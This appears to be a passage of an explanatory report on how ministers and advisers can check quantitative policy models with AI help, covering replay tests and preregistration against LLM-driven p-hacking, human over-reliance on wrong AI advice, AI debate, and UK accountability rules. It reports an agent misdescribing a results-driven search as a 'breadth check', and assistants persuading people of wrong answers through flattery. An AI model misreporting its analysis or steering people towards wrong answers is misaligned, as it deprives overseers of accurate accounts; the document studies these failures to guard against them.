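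In the simulated trials with no real effects, replay reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But replay also misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected the effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for the test chosen in advance. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 88% and 99%.

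The method also requires the presenter to supply the data, the original prompt and access to the same agent, and to pay for hundreds or thousands of replays. The agent must describe its analysis accurately. If the presenter tried five prompts and kept the one with the best result, replaying the agent with that prompt would not reveal the other four. The data must also consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, which rules out the national time series that finance ministries base their forecasts on.

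The method also requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often when it is replayed. In the simulated trials, 19 of Luna's 99 usable analyses never came up again in the replays, and the method treats findings from such analyses as not significant.

A minister's adviser will rarely be able to do all this, but can ask for the agent's log. In another test, Luna looked for a link between immigration and support for welfare. Its log shows that it tried six survey questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although it had described the search as a "breadth check". The finding was still statistically significant after the correction, which raised its p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

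### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers normally guard against specification search by preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. This gives little protection if a language model produces the data, because a researcher can privately try prompts on the model first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to the plan before the model exists. The researcher uses current models to choose the prompts, settings and statistical test, then registers them with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts.

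They tested this with two questions whose answers they knew. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they assumed was none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was about half the time. They put both questions to 20 language models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as the lower-calorie one at least 53% of the time.

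Combinations that worked as hacks on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% overall. In Thomas and colleagues' own preregistered experiment, six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

The remaining hacks may be less worrying than they look, at least for the diaries, because some that seemed to carry over may have reached the 53% threshold by chance. A model that guessed at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach it 31% of the time. A standard significance test would require 59%. The protocol also detected real effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

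Four of the six models released after the preregistration still allowed at least one hack, so waiting for a better model without committing to a plan is not enough. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible release. A researcher could still register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, although registries try to prevent this.

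The protocol prevents presenters from tuning prompts to a known model, but not from searching the underlying data. If a presenter has found one town where complaints happened to rise, and the AI labeled the letters accurately, the next model will label them the same way and show the same rise. Selective replay could address this kind of search if an agent did it, but not if the presenter did.

Neither remedy would have exposed Deloitte's invented books or a report that its authors had polished until an AI approved it. Nor would they help when a drug company submits the cheapest of 729 versions of its model, because there is no p-value to correct. The adviser can ask the company for the results of the other 728.

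## Whether people judge models better with AI help

A minister can receive a good AI critique of a model and still judge the model badly. Some of the problems the critique flags won't be real and some real ones won't matter to the decision, so somebody has to sort and weigh them. If it flags no problems, the minister has to decide how reassuring that is. Even specialists find the sorting tiresome. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, made extra work for authors and other reviewers, and could mislead the people making the decisions.

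Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment in which ministers, officials or board members judge a whole quantitative model with and without AI help. In the closest experiments, either trained researchers check real studies or lay people judge something much simpler than a model.

### Researchers checking studies with ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team got a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further checks. The organisers chose studies with coding errors that they had already found but not made public.

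One group of teams worked without AI, and another could use ChatGPT as much as it liked. In the third group, ChatGPT led the work, and teams were supposed to rely on its output instead of reading the article or looking at the data and code themselves.

| Average per team | No AI | With ChatGPT | ChatGPT led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
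| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. A major error is one that could in theory change a study's result, such as a mistake in constructing the outcome variable. The differences in how many minor errors the teams found could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that ChatGPT led teams to report more false errors, so the main problem was missed errors.

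It is less clear why ChatGPT's help would make researchers miss errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some teams may have put in less effort or left part of the responsibility to the AI. But among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT most found more errors than those that used it least, which over-reliance alone wouldn't explain. That comparison involves few teams, so the difference could be due to chance.

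The harm from AI assistance looks smaller when we count only the errors that the organisers already knew about. The average team missed 85% of these. The regression estimates imply that teams missed about 78% without AI, 82% with ChatGPT's assistance and 93% when ChatGPT led. The four-point gap between unassisted and assisted teams is well within the margin of error, so the evidence that assistance did harm depends on the count of all major errors, which varied enormously between teams.

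The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old. Claude Code alone reproduced 93% of results in a 2026 benchmark, so a repeat of the trial would probably show a much smaller gap in reproduction. The gap in finding errors might remain, because an agent can rerun faulty code without noticing the fault. The participants had training and files that a minister lacks. The teams led by ChatGPT did worst, and they were perhaps closest to a minister's position because they could not examine the study themselves.

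### When the AI is wrong

Experiments with lay people are less like model review, but they can measure precisely how people respond to bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered them again. The researchers had told the assistant to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group, and for the wrong answer otherwise.

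People who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust, accepting the always-correct assistant's advice 67% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-correct assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

Decision-makers seldom find out in time whether a model was right. A minister who approves a pension model may have to wait 20 years. An adviser can get some feedback on the assistant sooner by first testing it on a few old models whose faults are already known. This would show how often the assistant misses faults of those kinds.

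In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard resisted best. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a false answer, so these figures apply more to a chatbot supplied by the presenter than to one the minister's adviser chose.

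Expertise makes people a little harder to mislead. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the lay people were also wrong 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. A health economist on the minister's staff would presumably also be harder to mislead than the minister, but could still easily be misled.

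*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested nine forms of AI help for human raters. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgement roughly halved their odds of answering correctly, compared with raters who had no help. A rater who would have been right 60% of the time unaided would be right about 41% of the time with this help. When the help left out the AI's judgement, raters did not do significantly worse than without help.

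Part of the reason may be that an explanation makes people feel they have read enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked claims using an AI's verdict and a set of evidence documents. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% when the AI explained its verdict or its uncertainty. These explanations did little more than restate the verdict and how certain the AI was.

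*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on the same experiment, adds that some participants trusted evidence more when it contained statistics, even though they did not know where the numbers came from. This habit is worrying in anyone who judges quantitative models. It suggests that an adviser should ask the AI for the page or spreadsheet cell that each objection is based on, and look at it before reading the AI's overall verdict.

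*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports the experiment closest to an official's work. The 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. Someone who first expected 1,000 applications for a grant, and then saw two AI forecasts of 1,600, would typically end up at about 1,400. Whether they deferred too much or too little depends on how good the AI forecasts were, which they could hardly know.

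The experiment also tested whether one source of advice can correct for another. Suppose the true number is 1,000 and a participant's personal AI predicts 1,200. The organisation's own AI could deliberately answer 800, so that the two predictions average 1,000. In the experiment, this approach reduced the average error but did not eliminate it, because participants also gave weight to their own first guess. If that guess was 1,300 and all three numbers count equally, the final forecast is 1,100. A presenter who knows that the minister will consult an AI could misuse this method by exaggerating a forecast to offset the AI's expected criticism.

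None of these participants had a minister's staff, time or responsibility. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. People might think harder about a hospital budget than about a quiz question, but a minister with 40 papers to read before a meeting might not have time to.

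### Two AIs arguing against each other

If one AI adviser can talk people into a mistake, a second one arguing the other side might prevent it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They answered once on their own and again after three rounds of discussion. In some sessions they questioned a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. In others, two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other.

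Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, but accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. The next table shows the results of the single-adviser sessions.

| Participant's first answer | Adviser's position | Participants right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19% |

Wrong advice led about half of the participants who had answered correctly to abandon their answer, but correct advice led three-quarters of those who had answered incorrectly to fix theirs, so people did not just follow whatever they heard.

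The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single adviser, because real assistants are usually right more than half the time. If people had still responded at the rates in the table, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would have matched the debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would have brought accuracy to about 79%. Debate is therefore most attractive when the AI is unreliable or when nobody knows how reliable it is, as with most contestable assumptions in a policy model.

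Most of debate's advantage came from participants with mainstream views, who reached 71% accuracy with debate and 56% with one adviser. Among the sceptics, the gap was under five percentage points and could be due to chance. Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, whereas a single adviser tended to make them more confident whether they were right or wrong.

An adviser could imitate this by having one AI defend a model and another attack it, and questioning both. But the claims in the experiment were much easier to judge than a model. Each was a single sentence with an answer that experts had checked against scientific papers. A cost-effectiveness model may contain 50 assumptions, most of them partly justified, and the two AIs might spend three rounds on an assumption that hardly affects the result.

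### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that half of the models that reach a minister are faulty. An AI assistant flags a faulty one 81% of the time, which was Claude's recall for single errors planted in a spreadsheet, and wrongly flags a sound one 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, it would produce these reports:

| | Problem flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 405 | 95 | 500 |
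| Sound models | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| All models | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

Of the 545 models with a clean report, 450 are sound, so a clean report raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to about 83%. That is useful, but about one in six of these models is still faulty.

The chance that a model with a clean report is sound depends heavily on how many models are faulty to begin with. If 90% were faulty, 171 faulty models and 90 sound ones would get clean reports, so a model with a clean report would have only a 34% chance of being sound. The chance also depends on the kind of fault. GPT-5 found only 39% of the errors that researchers had designed to break a paper's main claim. At that rate, if half the models were faulty, a clean report would raise the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 60%.

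An AI will rarely return an empty list, judging by the long lists of flags in the spreadsheet tests. For the minister, a clean report is more likely to be a list of quibbles and the words "no serious problems". The calculation still works if a fault counts as "caught" only when the AI both finds it and recognises it as serious. The relevant rate is therefore lower than the AI's recall.

A model can also have more than one fault. If the AI has an 81% chance of catching each of three faults, independently of the others, it has a 53% chance (0.81³) of catching all three. Correcting everything on its list would therefore leave at least one fault behind 47% of the time. But the chance that it misses all three is only 0.7% (0.19³), so it would hardly ever report that such a model has no faults.

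This last figure is too optimistic, because misses are not independent. All the errors that Claude missed in the spreadsheet test were valid formulas or values that looked believable. An analyst who copies numbers carelessly from reports may make three such errors in the same model. In an extreme case, the AI would always catch visible faults and never catch believable ones, which would make up 19% of the total. If faults always came in threes of the same kind, the AI would then miss all three in 19% of faulty models, rather than in 0.7%. It would find all three in the other 81%, so its lists would be complete more often than if misses were independent, but finding no faults would be much weaker evidence that a model had none.

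Asking a second AI helps less than it seems, because AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how far AI reviewers caught the same planted errors in astrophysics papers. The correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means both catch exactly the same errors. Two AIs that each miss 19% of errors would both miss 3.6% of them if their misses were independent, but between 7% and 12% with correlations in that range.

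A second AI report is still useful. In the example with 1,000 models, one clean report raises the chance that a model is sound to 83%, and two independent clean reports would raise it to 96%. If the AIs' misses had a correlation of 0.5, two clean reports would raise it to about 88%. An adviser might gain more by giving the second AI something the first did not have, such as the source documents.

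### Shared blind spots

The same problem can spread from the AI to the people who use it. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' many biases differ from person to person and so partly cancel out. AI models trained on similar data are likely to share the same biases. If three officials each privately ask a similar chatbot about a quantitative model, the minister they advise may mistake their agreement for three independent opinions.

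Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, include this in a mathematical model of how a journal reviews papers. Each reviewer gives a noisy estimate of a paper's quality, and the editor averages the estimates. If m reviewers make independent errors, each with variance v, the average has a variance of v/m. If each pair of reviewers has errors with a correlation of ρ, the standard formula becomes

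v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With three reviewers and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 2v/3, the same as with 1.5 independent reviewers. Bhargava and colleagues still favour giving reviewers an AI report, because it can make their time more productive and because a journal can measure the effects of an AI that it provides. They also want authors to be able to answer the AI's report before the human reviewers begin.

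Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that human reviewers are valuable for what they add to the AI's assessment. If two reviewers read the same AI report, they may copy its mistakes, investigate similar things and miss the same problems. Giving the report to only one of them can be better, because that reviewer gets the AI's help while the other still investigates independently.

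An invented example shows how this can happen. Two economists review a drug model that contains a formula error and a doubtful assumption about how long the drug works. The AI's report identifies the formula error, which neither economist would have found, but does not mention the assumption. Each economist has a 50% chance of questioning the assumption without the report, but only a 30% chance after reading it, because the report draws their attention to the formula error.

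| Who reads the AI report | Formula error found | Assumption questioned by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither economist | No | 75% |
| One economist | Yes | 65% |
| Both economists | Yes | 51% |

Giving the report to one economist is enough to catch the formula error, and it preserves more independent scrutiny than giving it to both. If reading the report made the economists better at questioning assumptions, giving it to both would be best. Gans therefore argues that the right policy depends on how the AI affects reviewers' effort and the questions they investigate, and on whether they follow the rules.

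Withholding the AI report until the human reviews are in only partly solves the problem. Gans points out that reviewers who know in advance what the AI will check may change what they investigate. An economist might stop rereading formulas and spend the time on assumptions, which could be useful, but would be harmful if the AI is bad at checking formulas. Reviewers may also already be using AI privately, in which case an official report can help if it replaces some of their reliance on tools that all make similar errors.

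There is very little evidence on how much reading the same report makes people's judgments more similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study in which four people rated a conference paper based on one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean that the critique informed everyone equally well or that it hid a real disagreement, but with only one paper and four people, it might also be due to chance.

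Gans proposes that journals test whether AI reports help reviewers by giving them to a random subset of reviewers and comparing how much reviewers disagree with and without them. Journals could do this without knowing the quality of any paper. A ministry that reviews dozens of models a year could run the same experiment on its own staff.

### Who is responsible for the verdict

British rules leave the responsibility with people. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, last reviewed in August 2024, requires that AI add to human involvement rather than replace it. Organisations that submit evidence must declare and explain their use of AI, and they remain accountable for the content. These organisations include EAGs as well as drug companies, so an EAG that uses AI for evidence or reporting is responsible for any mistakes the AI makes.

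NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (October 2025) are advisory and cover an assessing body's use of AI to evaluate a company's submission. The body remains responsible for the final decision, and accountability does not pass to the company that made the tool. The principles call for training for committee members and for human experts at critical stages, including clinicians and epidemiologists where the task needs them. They also warn about sycophancy.

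One of the principles is to compare an AI's accuracy with typical human error rates as well as with perfection. This is sensible, because Brodeur and colleagues' teams missed many known errors when they worked without AI. But an error rate that is acceptable when the AI's check is one of several independent checks may be unacceptable when it is the only one.

NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025), the report that accompanies the principles, suggests running a mock appraisal alongside a real one. In one version, a company would make its usual submission and an EAG would critique it with AI help. If a committee then based its verdict on that critique, and NICE compared it with the real committee's verdict, this would come close to the experiment that nobody has run. The report also records a worry that junior economists could lose basic skills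 if AI takes over the modelling work they now learn from. This could weaken NICE's safeguard within a few years, because its rules depend on people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

The current edition of *The AQuA Book*, which the Government Analysis Function published in July 2025, divides responsibility among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it independently, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. A team can fill a role, but one individual has to be accountable for it. The same person may sometimes hold several roles, but can never be both analyst and assurer.

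The Government Analysis Function discusses AI as a kind of black-box model that needs assurance, and has no separate rules for using AI as the assurer. Since each role needs an accountable individual, a person would have to answer for the assurance even if an AI did nearly all the checking. To keep assurance independent, the guidance requires the analyst and the assurer to be different people, but if one builds the model with an AI and the other checks it with the same AI, both may miss the errors that the AI misses.

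The guidance already calls for an assurance statement setting out the known limitations when there has been too little time for proper checks. A department that relied mainly on AI could use this statement to tell the minister which AI read the formulas, whether anyone traced the inputs to their sources, and which assumptions no human expert had examined.
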